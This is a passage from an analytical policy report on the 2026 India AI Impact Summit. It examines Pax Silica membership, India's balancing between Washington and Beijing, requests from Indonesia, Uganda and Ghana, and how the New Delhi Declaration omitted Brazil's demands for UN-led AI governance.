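In February Dias and Görgen both counted twelve members of Pax Silica, and Görgen listed India as the twelfth. India was more likely the tenth to sign. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January. These nine and India are also the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat". The count of twelve probably includes governments that had attended meetings but had not yet signed.

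The pact has more than doubled in size since. Nine new parties joined at a summit in Washington on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the pact, then put the total at 24 countries in an interview for IANS's *AI security* (2026). ITIF counted 25 signatories by August, and the pact seems to have had 26 countries by November. The European Union is a member in its own right, as the European Commission signed for it in June, according to the Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

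The Pax Silica members that matter most to Brazil are in Latin America. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama joined in June, Startmag reports, and Paraguay joined later. Argentina and Paraguay belong to Mercosur, but its rule on joint negotiation did not stop them because Pax Silica does not deal with tariffs. If Lula wants South America to bargain over AI as a bloc, he will have to work with neighbours that have already made their own arrangements with the United States, the strongest party they would be bargaining with.

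### What India signed on 20 February

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, signed the Pax Silica Declaration with Helberg on the sidelines of the summit. The two governments also signed the AI Opportunity Partnership at an event that Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI attended.

The partnership goes further on regulation than the pact does. IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* reports that the two countries pledged to align their regulatory systems, strengthen supply chains for chips and energy, and encourage private innovation, and that they rejected a "paralysis of fear" about AI. According to Kerala Kaumudi, they also agreed to build the future of AI on "trusted collaboration, economic security, and free enterprise". Lula seems unlikely to sign such a statement, and India seems even less likely to help write strict common rules for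 big tech.

Yet the pledge probably changed little in India. The government had already decided against a general AI law, and guidelines it issued in November 2025 rely mostly on existing statutes. The partnership also didn't stop it from giving orders to American platforms. On the same day, 20 February, new Indian rules took effect that require platforms to label AI-made content and to take down unlawful material within three hours of an official order, down from 36. Brazil has no rules this severe, and civil-liberties groups in India dislike them for good reason. But the rules show that a government can sign a paper praising free enterprise and still regulate companies strictly.

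India and the United States have continued the arrangement. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, met Helberg in Washington in April, and they agreed to focus on AI and critical minerals, according to Onmanorama's *India, US deepen tech ties under Pax Silica* (2026).

The San Francisco Declaration of November goes further than the original pact. The ten governments adopted a common framework for identifying technologies and infrastructure that need protection, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The technologies include software, materials and know-how that a hostile buyer could use for military or economic advantage, and the infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The signatories, who describe themselves as "aligned partners", call for stronger enforcement of national rules and have proposed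 five working groups to settle the details.

This is still a political declaration, and Bureaucracy Times notes that it leaves open how governments will carry it out. But export controls start with lists of sensitive technology. If the working groups agree on a list, India will come under pressure to apply it to Chinese buyers and suppliers, and the phrase "respective policies" will give India less protection than before.

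### India between Washington and Beijing

India listed China among the signatories of the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February, one day after joining a pact whose main purpose, according to Jewish Insider, is to reduce dependence on China. India could do both because neither text names China as a problem or requires members to stop trading with it. Helberg has helped by saying publicly that the pact "is not about China, but about America".

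India has its own reasons to be wary of China. It had already begun to require government approval for Chinese investment when a border clash in 2020 killed twenty Indian soldiers. After the clash, India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, and Indian carmakers ran short of them. Relations then improved. Modi visited China that August for the first time in seven years, and direct flights resumed in the autumn. Throughout this period, India imported more than $100 billion of Chinese goods a year, including many of the components for its electronics factories. India therefore needs other suppliers, but it also needs its Chinese ones until it finds them.

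India has shown the same caution in choosing AI models. After the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a cheap open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, Vaishnaw promised in January 2025 to host it on Indian servers. India had banned Chinese apps to keep Indians' data from going to China, and a downloaded model running on Indian servers doesn't send data there.

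India also chaired BRICS in 2026 and hosted its summit in September, with AI on the agenda. It was discussing AI cooperation with Beijing about two months before it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Washington. Chairing BRICS gave China a reason to keep working with a member of an American pact, and let India show other developing countries that it had not changed sides. Helberg told IANS that Pax Silica is "very flexible", and India can keep working with both powers as long as he means it. That will become much harder if either power makes exclusivity a condition, and the American texts are slowly moving toward such a condition.

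### Did India break ranks?

Görgen thinks India has already chosen. He argues that it had the standing to speak for much of the Global South and could have proposed stronger institutions, but its "real priority lay elsewhere". In his view, the New Delhi Declaration is a list of principles for nearly 90 governments, while Pax Silica is a "concrete agreement" in which a dozen of them decide who gets advanced chips. Rafael Zanatta, who directs Data Privacy Brasil and attended the summit, complained to Dias that over the previous year Modi had accelerated work on minerals and chips, data centres and workforce training in a way "very much aligned with what the US wants and needs".

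Görgen is mistaken about the documents, at least. The Pax Silica Declaration is as vague as the New Delhi one and allocates no chips. He also describes the pact as resting on export controls and coordinated subsidies, but the text provides for neither. Pax Silica is more consequential because the government with the most influence over chips wants it to work.

Zanatta's observation is accurate, but it doesn't show that Washington shaped the policy. India launched its semiconductor programme in December 2021, with $10 billion in subsidies, when Joe Biden was president and Pax Silica did not exist. Almost any large developing country would like chip factories, mineral processing and skilled workers. Brazil's AI plan funds a supercomputer and training, and its government is trying to attract foreign data centres, so by the same standard Lula would also be fairly well aligned with the United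 States.

The objection still holds only for the common front. According to Startmag, Helberg contrasts "innovation sovereignty" with the "digital sovereignty" found in UN forums, which he thinks leads to "synchronized mediocrity". South Asian Herald (2026) quotes his view that the future of AI will depend on "who builds first". Brazil needs India's help to argue the opposite, but India has now promised Washington to bring the two countries' regulatory systems closer together. India's rules for platforms suggest it may never act on that promise. Even so, it is harder now than in January for Brazilian diplomats to persuade India to co-sponsor binding rules at the UN.

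An Indian official might reply that the common front had little to offer. India had just spent six months under a 50% US tariff, and BRICS had done nothing effective about it. By joining the pact, India improved its relations with the United States, which sells the chips, while keeping its seat in BRICS and its freedom to regulate. The case is strong for India, but a smaller country such as Ghana would get much less from joining.

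India seems to have weakened the front, as its critics charge, but not on Washington's orders. The front was already weak before February, since India apparently never felt bound by the BRICS statement it had signed in Rio.

### What staying outside costs Brazil

Görgen's most practical worry is that if the concierge service puts members first in line for chips, Brazil will wait longer for the processors it needs to train models in Portuguese. He expects the disadvantage to grow with each generation of hardware. This is possible, but there is no public evidence yet that a member has received chips that a non-member could not get. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries, including Brazil and India. For now, Brazil's main obstacles are price and the waiting list. That could change if Washington brings back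 quotas, since it would presumably exempt its partners first.

The disadvantage would also affect some Brazilian organisations more than others. Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy chips for their data centres in Brazil through their own contracts, so a Brazilian company can rent advanced processors whether or not its government has joined anything. A university or ministry that wants to own its machines is in a weaker position. If exclusion has an effect, it will push Brazil towards renting from the companies Lula criticises.

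Brazil might also lose investment in minerals by staying outside Pax Silica. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* places Brazil among the countries that extract and refine raw materials for the chip industry, along with Australia and Chile, which are now both members. Investors looking for a safe place for a refinery might prefer those two. But the buyers in Pax Silica want rare earths from outside China, and Brazil has too much for them to ignore. In 2025 the American government's development bank approved a loan of more than $450 million for Serra Verde, a rare-earth mine in central Brazil, with no pact involved. India signed a minerals agreement with Brazil the day after India joined Pax Silica.

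Despite these disadvantages, staying out spares Brazil obligations that would constrain it more than they constrain India. India had banned Chinese apps and was screening Chinese investors long before it signed, so joining the pact mostly meant continuing those policies. China buys more than a quarter of Brazil's exports, and its companies supply much of the equipment in Brazilian telephone networks. TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, has announced a data centre in the state of Ceará worth about 200 billion reais. As a member, Brazil would have to explain how these ties fit with "trusted" networks and tighter investment screening. The declaration would not force Brazil to cancel the data centre, but Helberg would certainly raise the matter. It is also unclear whether Brazil could have joined in February, since Washington chose whom to invite and had only recently been punishing Brazil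 with tariffs.

Membership does not guarantee steady access to American AI, either. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Customers in Britain, Japan and India presumably lost access for those nineteen days like everybody else, though it is unclear whether Washington offered any partner government an exception. The Pax Silica summit took place in the middle of that period. Helberg praised innovation and enterprise there as the path to prosperity, according to *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (The National, 2026).

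Once a ministry has downloaded an open-weight model's parameters, no government can make the developer take them back. The risk is instead that the model lags behind the best closed ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. A three-month lag hardly matters to a tax office or a school system, which can take a year to approve new software, but it may matter a great deal to a software exporter competing with American firms, or to a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest model.

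Open-weight models still require chips. The largest need at least a full server of high-end processors, and serving millions of citizens takes many such servers. Moonshot could also stop publishing its newer models, leaving Brazil with a copy that still worked but gradually became outdated. A Chinese model's answers may also omit or distort subjects that Beijing censors, so a ministry has to test the model and perhaps retrain it before public use.

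For most public services, Brazil loses little by staying outside Pax Silica today. It can rent American chips, download Chinese or American models and sell minerals to both sides. Brazil would be much worse off if the United States began rationing chips by membership. Its least expensive protection would be to buy more of its own computing capacity before that happens.

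## What Indonesia, Uganda and Ghana sought

Brazil has a supercomputer to upgrade and a budget for buying more chips. Many smaller countries in New Delhi had neither, so they needed outside help. Press coverage early in the summit gave the impression, on thin evidence, that Indonesia, Uganda and Ghana had begun to look for that help together, which would have made them the first members of Lula's bloc.

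### The interviews of 16 February

The Indian news agency ANI published the original story, *Global South cooperation takes centre stage at India AI impact summit 2026* (Adhana, 2026), on the summit's first day. Adhana wrote that policymakers had "gathered to strengthen cooperation" and quoted one official from each of the three countries. The story consists of short interviews and mentions no meeting of the three delegations, no joint text and no agreement. ITWeb Africa's *Global South wins hearts at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) retold it as an effort to "forge strategic partnerships" and quoted the Ghanaian official as seeing "a clear appetite for deeper collaboration", words that do not appear in ANI's story.

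Neither account gives evidence of formal talks among the three governments. No wider coalition seems to have come out of the week either. *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, a review by the South African policy institute Research ICT Africa, found "no new multilateral coalitions formed among middle powers" and called this a missed opportunity.

At least two of the officials were too junior to commit their governments to anything. Irene Karungi Sekitoleko is a senior infrastructure engineer at Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, and Maxwell Ababio is head of technology and ethics at Ghana's Data Protection Commission. ANI places the Indonesian, Kautsarina Adam, at the "Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, Indonesia", but that is the Ugandan ministry's name, and Indonesia's is the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs. TelSoc's *Ms Kautsarina*,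 an author page on an Australian telecommunications society's site, lists someone of that name at a Ministry of Communication and Information Technology, the Indonesian ministry's former English name. This is probably the same person, but her exact post in 2026 is uncertain.

Their answers are still useful, because people who run systems often know better than ministers what their offices lack.

### Indonesia

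Adam hoped for help with AI skills, public awareness and regulation. She also told ANI, "We can use data set from India", without saying which one. Medical data might be more useful than recordings of Tamil or Marathi speech, which can't be used to teach a model Javanese. India and Indonesia have more tuberculosis cases than any other countries, so Indian chest X-rays could help train a model for Indonesian clinics, if Indian privacy law allowed the transfer.

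Indonesia needs less help with language because it already has Sahabat, a family of models that work in Indonesian and several of the country's other languages. Chakravorty (2026), in *India and Indonesia*, calls it a pioneering effort that other countries should copy. He adds that Indonesia is investing in GPUs and data centres, and that the concentration of AI talent there rose almost 200% between 2016 and 2024, although this growth rate gives little indication of how many specialists the country has now. Still, Indonesia came to New Delhi with something to offer as well as requests, and it was already a BRICS member.

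Indonesia wants AI to serve as a public good and sees itself as a "bridge country" between different interests, according to RRI's *Indonesia Joins Global South, Pushes AI as a Public Good* (2026). More than 80% of Indonesians are already online, so Nezar Patria, the deputy minister of communication and digital affairs, emphasized what they can do there. "What is needed is meaningful access," he said. RRI reports that Togo stressed training and stronger public institutions, while Egypt wanted national control of data and rules that protect the public without stifling innovation.

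Economists use "public good" more strictly, to mean something that many people can use at once without using it up and that its owner can't easily deny to anyone. An open-weight model comes close to this once its developer has released it. A GPU does not, because while a hospital in Jakarta is using it, a school in Papua can't. Making compute available to everyone therefore means that somebody has to pay for a lot of it, and Patria does not say who in the reported remarks. Indonesia's white paper on AI names the state budget as the main source of funding, according to Universitas Gadjah Mada, but that approach is of little use to a country with a much smaller budget.

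Indonesia's record explains why Adam mentioned regulation. In December 2023 the ministry issued a circular with temporary guidelines on the ethical use of AI. In January 2025 the minister, Meutya Hafid, said, "Within three months, we will create the regulation," according to The Jakarta Post's *Government vows to complete AI regulation in three months* (2025). That deadline passed, and by September the government expected to issue a roadmap and a set of rules on ethics, safety and security, both as presidential regulations, before the end of the year, according to UIII's *AI regulations slated for this year amid talent, investment shortage* (2025).

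In 2026 Hafid was still arguing that Indonesia "must have its own regulations". MLex describes the presidential regulation as "upcoming", with a comprehensive AI law to follow. ANTARA's *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026) reports that Hafid supported her case by citing an app that had collected people's biometric data. But the government blocked that app in 2025 without an AI regulation, so it still has some power to act despite the delay.

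### Uganda and Ghana

Sekitoleko wanted Uganda to learn how India writes its governance frameworks and expands systems that suit local conditions. She also asked for compute. "We don't have enough infrastructure," she told ANI, and she hoped for partnerships with "different countries that have come to this summit". She did not limit this to developing countries, so an American or French offer would also have met her request.

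Three days later Uganda's minister, Chris Baryomunsi, told a session for ministers that his government was completing an AI policy that would cover how to benefit from the technology, reduce the harm and handle the ethical questions. According to the transcript published by Digital Watch, he said countries "should not go it alone" and offered to work with India and everyone else in the room.

India had already given this kind of help to Tanzania, Uganda's neighbour. In the same session, Tanzania's minister thanked officials at India's IT ministry, whose advice had guided her country's digital infrastructure. Tanzania now has a national AI framework for 2026 to 2034 and more than 50 pilot projects in fields such as farming, health and transport.

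Such advice also spreads a country's view of regulation. India has no general AI law, so a Ugandan official who studies the Indian model will probably bring back a fairly light approach. Brazil would rather other countries follow the stricter approach in its own AI bill, but its Congress had not yet passed the bill, and a Ugandan ministry that needs a text to adapt will prefer one already in force.

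Ghana asked for the least. It had a draft national AI strategy as early as 2022 but was still working on the final version in February 2026. Ababio described that work and Ghana's cooperation with Rwanda through policy networks that ANI does not name. Rwanda is a sensible partner because it adopted a national AI policy in 2023. Ababio also counted India as "part of our network" and said Ghana had already learned a lot from it.

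Other countries were in a similar position. Botswana's assistant minister told the same session that his government was drafting an AI policy, and Zimbabwe's deputy minister said his had just finished a strategy and would launch it soon. Governments at this stage need staff and examples more than they need a position on who should govern AI worldwide. None of the three officials mentioned UN rules in the interviews, nor did Baryomunsi in his speech. This suggests that UN rules were not the first thing they thought of, but it is weak evidence of indifference, since ANI had asked about the summit and about cooperation.

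### Co-chairs of the working groups

Some developing countries formally helped prepare the summit's results. Each of the seven working groups had an Indian chair and two other countries as co-chairs. IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth* confirms that Indonesia and the Netherlands co-chaired the group on economic growth and social good. Egypt's minister said that Egypt co-chaired the group on "democratising" AI resources, which dealt with access to compute and data. Rwanda co-chaired the group on human capital, which covered skills and jobs. Developing countries were therefore at least helping to lead discussions on the subjects the three officials had raised with ANI.

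But India kept most of the control. Zanatta (2025), in *Briefing sobre a Cúpula de Impacto de IA de 2026*, lists the chairs of the seven groups, all of them senior Indian officials or academics. Saurabh Garg, who led the group on AI resources, had previously run the authority in charge of Aadhaar. Zanatta also describes Indian government representatives as the "pen holders", diplomatic jargon for the people who draft a text. Co-chairs could argue for changes to the drafts, but India had written them. The declaration only "takes note of" much of what the groups produced, meaning that signatories acknowledged it without committing to it.

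Campaigners from developing countries had even less access. The AI summits have no formal procedure for involving civil society, and groups from the Global South had trouble getting Indian visas and paying for the trip. Zanatta expected the 26 organisations in the Global South Alliance to rely on its Indian members to speak for them.

### African representation

Indonesia is on the list of the declaration's endorsers published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), but Uganda and Ghana are not. Nigeria, South Africa, Togo, Zimbabwe and Malaysia are also missing. South Africa is the only one of the eleven BRICS members that did not endorse the declaration.

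Several countries signed late. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), and Colombia followed. No African country was among them, and Uganda and Ghana were still not listed as signatories at the end of May.

The list of signatories does not include countries' reasons for signing or not signing, and ministers' speeches are a poor guide to them. The Egyptian and Tanzanian ministers endorsed the declaration in their speeches, and both countries signed. But Malaysia's minister cited the declaration with approval and Zimbabwe's deputy minister congratulated India on the summit, and neither country signed. Baryomunsi thanked India warmly but did not mention the declaration.

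Lillian Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, a digital-policy group based in Kampala, thinks the small number of African signatures points to either poor consultation or an agenda that did not match Africa's priorities. Either could be true, but slow cabinet approval of the text could also explain the missing signatures.

Nalwoga complains more generally that Africa was barely represented at a summit meant for the Global South. She counts two African leaders, from Mauritius and Seychelles, and ministers from only Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. She also reports that 92 countries attended the summit and that 11 African countries endorsed the declaration.

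Some of these figures are wrong. The foreign ministry's list has 12 African countries, and 92 is the number of endorsers, including two organisations, not the number of countries that attended. The transcript of the ministers' session also includes speeches by ministers from Uganda, Tanzania and Morocco and junior ministers from Botswana and Zimbabwe. At least nine African countries therefore had a minister of some rank at the summit, more than twice Nalwoga's count.

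Her complaint still holds after the corrections. Of Africa's 54 UN member states, 12 (22%) endorsed the declaration, compared with 78 of the 139 (56%) in the rest of the world. Singh and colleagues counted 22 heads of state or government in New Delhi, and two Africans would be less than a tenth of them.

Some of these countries got little time at the ministers' session. The chair, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called most countries in alphabetical order. About an hour and a half after the session was due to end, he asked many of the remaining delegates to submit written statements instead. He still let Uganda and Zimbabwe, which were near the end of the alphabet, and three UN bodies speak. The United States, Britain and the European Commission had spoken much earlier.

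### Why a supplier can look better than a bloc

In one of those earlier speeches, Michael Kratsios of the White House made an offer that bore directly on Sekitoleko's request. He described the American technology stack, from chips to applications for farming and health, and told the ministers, "We want all of these to be available to all of you." He thought that talk of haves and have-nots distracted from the real task of adopting the best technology, and he promised "trade over aid". China's vice-minister, Chen Jiachang, mentioned a cheaper option, a Chinese open-source community with more than 140,000 models that anyone can use.

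A bloc of countries that are all short of chips can't match the American offer. A supplier can open a cloud account for a single ministry within days, but a bloc must first agree on what to ask for and then negotiate for it. Chips that arrive after three years of talks may also be a generation or two behind.

A government that takes the supplier's offer may also lose little if a bloc later succeeds. If Uganda signs a contract with an American cloud company this year, and a group led by Brazil wins UN rules on AI companies five years from now, those rules would normally protect Ugandans too, even though Uganda did none of the negotiating. When every small country reasons like this, too few are left to negotiate. Economists call this free-riding, and it is a more serious problem for Lula than any lack of sympathy for his aims.

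Buying from a supplier also has drawbacks, and Kenya's minister, William Kabogo, described the main one. He told the session that access "cannot be reduced to access to applications alone". A country that lacks affordable compute, a cloud it can trust, data that represents its people, and its own researchers remains a customer for systems that other countries design.

But Kenya was also dealing with richer countries. Italy's minister, Adolfo Urso, announced that Italy, India and Kenya would sign a technical letter of intent on AI at the summit. He also said an Italian programme with the UN's development agency had made available more than 1.5 million hours of computing over three years and had selected 130 African start-ups. If he meant hours on a single chip, that is about as much as 57 chips running day and night for those three years, while India's national programme has 38,000 chips.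 The Italian help is useful, especially to a start-up with no compute, but it will not give African countries the foundations that Kabogo wants.

Costa Rica's minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, similarly pointed out that Latin America and the Caribbean supply 35% of the world's lithium and 40% of its copper, and asked the leading AI countries to treat the region as "co-designers". Her position resembled Lula's, but Costa Rica joined Pax Silica four months later.

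Developing countries might be able to get compute by sharing what they have. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published three days before the summit, starts from India's arrangement. Private companies there own and run the chips, while the government decides who may use them and at what price, and pays up to 40% of the cost for start-ups and researchers. Start-ups that build their own large models can have the full cost covered, though firms in the scheme must give the state a stake of roughly 2% to 4%.

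Neither Uganda nor Ghana could simply copy this, because India has a large public budget, many engineers and a market that suppliers want to enter. A group of African countries might manage it together. South Africa already lets researchers from across the Southern African Development Community use its national computing centre, so the smaller members do not have to build their own. Uganda and Ghana do not belong to that community, so they would need a similar arrangement in their own regions.

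Sharma and Munga make three proposals:

- Build on programmes that already exist, for example by linking India's AI programme with the Africa AI Council so that African start-ups can use shared compute.
- Set up temporary working groups on particular obstacles, run by the institutions that do the work. A compute group could bring together Indian officials, Brazil's public computing centres and African hosts to write common purchasing guidance.
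- Have the participating countries put in money of their own, so that outside donors add to a plan instead of supplying one.

The second proposal would give Brazil something practical to offer, and it has done similar work before. Starting in the 1970s, its agricultural research agency, Embrapa, took farming methods developed on the Brazilian savannah to African countries, including Ghana, Mozambique and Senegal. Yields rose in some regions, but elsewhere the methods damaged the soil and used too much water, and farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia had to develop versions that used fewer resources. Countries that borrow Indian or Brazilian AI systems should expect to adapt them too, so they need engineers who can change the systems as well as operate them.

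The third proposal is probably the hardest, since the countries with the least compute also have the least money to contribute. But even a modest fund would let several of them place one order together. Chip makers with waiting lists have little reason to offer a discount, though they may take one large order more seriously than separate small ones. A buying group would also be easier to keep together than the bloc Lula described, because a country that left would lose its share of the servers.

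## Was Brazil's agenda sidelined?

Lula left New Delhi without a bloc, and his government endorsed a declaration that omits his main demand. Dias concluded that Lula's multilateral agenda had failed "where it mattered most". She is right about the wording, but officials had settled it before Lula spoke. The most striking detail she reports, that he was reluctant to sign, comes from one sentence by one commentator.

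### Brazil's demands and the text

The declaration is about 900 words long. The table compares the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs with what Lula asked for in New Delhi and the main requests in the 2025 BRICS statement.

| What Brazil wanted | Nearest wording in the declaration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The UN leads on AI rules | "existing international and other initiatives" | Missing |
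| Governments regulate big tech | "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks" | Mostly missing |
| Countries get a fair return on their data | None | Missing |
| A few companies no longer control algorithms and infrastructure | "affordability of and access to AI resources" | Access only |
| Protection for privacy, human rights and creative work | None | Missing |
| Protection of elections from AI-made falsehoods | None | Missing |
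| Each country sets its own rules | "respecting national sovereignty" and "respecting national laws" | Present, briefly |
| Open-source AI | "Open-source AI applications", but only "where appropriate" | Weakened |
| Internet access for people without it | "meaningful and affordable connectivity" | Present |
| Investment in local talent | A section on skills and training | Present |

Brazil did well on requests that imposed little on anyone, such as training and internet access, but badly on anything that would have put duties on a company or given the UN a say over American companies.

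The word "data" does not appear in the declaration, although Lula had told the leaders that the big platforms' profits depend on "the exploitation of personal data, the invasion of the right to privacy", according to Responsible Statecraft. The passage that comes closest to addressing market power is about making AI resources cheaper and easier to get. Google could accept that passage as easily as Lula could, because a country can rent a foreign company's servers cheaply without owning any.

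The declaration also omits the terms "Global South" and "developing countries" and refers to "all countries" instead, which is odd because India had promoted the summit as the first in the Global South. This could matter in later negotiations because a poor government can't claim special treatment under a text that treats all countries alike. World Trade Organization agreements, by contrast, name developing countries and give them longer deadlines and lighter obligations.

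The text mentions "national sovereignty" once, in a subordinate clause. The signatories promise to respect it while they work towards a shared understanding of how AI can serve humanity. That promise discourages interference but doesn't help a country build anything. In his CircleID commentary, Görgen complains that the text contains nothing on technology transfer or on compulsory licensing, which would force a company to let others use its model.

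Görgen also argues that the declaration "strips the United Nations of central responsibility" and relies on the multistakeholder model. The first claim is exaggerated, since a non-binding summit text can't take anything away from the UN. The second has more support, because the declaration uses "multistakeholder" twice, each time beside "international cooperation", and never uses "multilateral". But Brazil doesn't oppose the multistakeholder model itself. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee brings together officials, companies, academics and campaigners, and Görgen is an alternate member, according to his CircleID author page, *James Görgen*.

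*AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the Latin American digital-rights group Derechos Digitales, reads the text more generously. It welcomes the text's "references to multilateral processes under way" and sees them as support for the UN's work. The only wording that fits is a phrase in the preamble, "In complementarity with existing international and other initiatives". A Brazilian diplomat could cite this phrase in favour of the UN's new AI bodies, but an American diplomat could just as well cite it in favour of Pax Silica.

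### How the clauses avoid commitment

The declaration uses "voluntary" ten times, "non-binding" three times and "take note of" six times. In the section on access to AI resources, for example, the signatories "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI "as a voluntary and non-binding framework". They therefore acknowledged the Charter without committing to follow it, and the declaration itself is not binding.

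The clause on the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, is stranger. Signatories "recognize the development of" this "voluntary and non-binding" platform, which means they accept that it is being built. A collection of software tools could hardly bind anyone, so "non-binding" has no legal effect here. Its inclusion suggests that at least one government wanted that reassurance in every clause.

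The energy section uses a slightly firmer verb. The signatories recognise that a set of principles "would guide us towards" efficient AI, but the principles are again voluntary, and the text contains no target or date for judging whether they worked.

Many critics focused on this softness. Amnesty International objected that voluntary pledges can't replace enforceable rules, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises the argument of Marília Maciel, who saw a retreat from "even modest collective ambition". The critics are right about the text, though it is unclear what they could have expected from this format. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the earlier summits were not set up to produce binding standards either.

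The declaration's softness makes the missing UN reference harder to excuse. The General Assembly had already created both a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue due in Geneva in July. The signatories could have taken note of them without committing to anything, and they did take note of several newer and less important projects. DFRLab calls the omission "particularly striking". Mentioning the UN would have taken only one more clause, so India probably left it out on purpose rather than for brevity.

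### The draft of 10 February

European Union documents show how early India did so. The European Commission told member states on 15 January that it meant to enter talks on a declaration, according to the Austrian Parliament's register entry *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026). On 10 February, officials in Brussels sent a "revised" draft to the member states' telecommunications experts. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text.

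Between the two versions, someone corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", deleted a blank space for the number of countries, and added a comma. No policy wording changed, and the UN, multilateralism, developing countries and data were already missing from the earlier version, nine days before Lula spoke.

On 13 February the Council of the EU circulated the text that the Commission was to endorse, which was the second step in the Council's procedure for non-binding documents. Changing the substance after that would probably have meant going back to the 27 member governments. India therefore had a practical reason to refuse late amendments, whoever proposed them.

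Brazil's diplomats knew roughly what to expect. Before the trip, Eugênio Vargas Garcia, the ambassador who heads the foreign ministry's science and technology department, briefed reporters. Correia (2026) wrote after the briefing, in *Lula vai à Ásia para fortalecer parcerias*, that the declaration was likely to be short so that countries could reach consensus. He also reported that Brazil was taking part in working groups on a repository to increase trust in AI systems and on a guidance note. These are almost certainly the Trusted AI Commons and its "voluntary guidance note", both of which the declaration mentions. So Brazil did contribute to something the summit produced, although it was one of the least controversial parts.

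Given these dates, Lula was probably using his speech to put Brazil's position on record for other governments and for the UN talks in Geneva. Unless he didn't know the schedule, he can't have been seriously trying to amend the declaration. If Brazilian officials fought for a reference to the UN, they did so privately in January or early February.

The February draft is marked as revised, so there was at least one earlier version, but none appears to be public, and nobody outside the talks can tell whether India removed a reference to the UN or never wrote one. If India removed it, Brazil or another country had secured it and then lost it. If India never wrote one, Brazil may have pushed for it and failed, or may have decided that a host's declaration was not worth contesting.

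### Publication and the count of endorsers

The declaration is dated 19 February, but that is weak evidence of when governments agreed to it. The draft of 10 February already included the statement that the participants "gathered in New Delhi on 19 February 2026". Governments were still adding their names after the 19th, so the text had no clear date of adoption.

On Friday 20 February the European Commission quoted the declaration's first sentence in a press release, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), before India had published the text. The same day India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said more than 70 signatories had joined and he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The final text matches the February draft, which supports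 his account that India was using the extra day to add signatories.

The declaration came out on Saturday with 88 endorsers, which The National (2026) broke down into 86 countries and two international organisations. The count had reached 89 by early Monday, according to MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026), and later signatures brought it to 92. That total includes the two organisations, so Singh and colleagues seem to count them twice when they report 92 countries plus two organisations.

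Görgen made a different mistake when he wrote that India joined Pax Silica "on the very same day that the multilateral declaration was adopted", which he took as a sign of its real priorities. India joined the pact on 20 February, but the declaration is dated the 19th and was published on the 21st. The slip is understandable, because the summit had been due to end on the 20th, and DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) also gives that as the date of adoption. His broader point about India's priorities hardly depends on the exact day, though the dates give little support to his picture of one ceremony ending as another began.

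### Who wanted the UN left out

DGA Group thinks India softened parts of the declaration "under external pressure", but does not say who applied it. It cites the renaming of the "AI Safety Commons" to the Trusted AI Commons and the absence of "inclusivity", a central theme of Modi's own speech. The February draft already has the new name and lacks "inclusivity", so any pressure on these points came before that draft.

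The United States is the obvious candidate. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI and added that the Trump administration had said so "many times". He had told the UN Security Council much the same in September 2025. But Brookings notes that his New Delhi speech also called regulatory frameworks a "necessity", by which he meant national ones. Washington objects to other governments writing rules for American companies, and UN leadership would give them a chance to do that.

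The other major powers had less reason to object. China and Russia belong to BRICS, whose leaders had called for UN leadership on AI, as Cardoso reported. The EU sided with the UN in New Delhi. According to DGA Group, it endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some projects it thought duplicated existing UN mechanisms.

The Paris summit offers a rough comparison. In its February 2025 statement, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's panel and dialogue, and the United States refused to sign. A year later India produced a text without either, and the United States signed. The UN commitments don't explain the whole difference, because the Paris statement also dealt at length with inclusion and sustainability, which the Trump administration disliked at least as much.

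India probably left the UN out to secure the American signature, but this is an inference. The evidence does not prove that an American official asked India to delete anything. India may have anticipated the objection, since it wanted as many signatures as possible, including that of the United States, which had refused to sign last time. India also had its own reasons, as it was about to join a US-led pact and sign a bilateral AI statement that was, in its own words, "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

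### Was Lula reluctant to sign?

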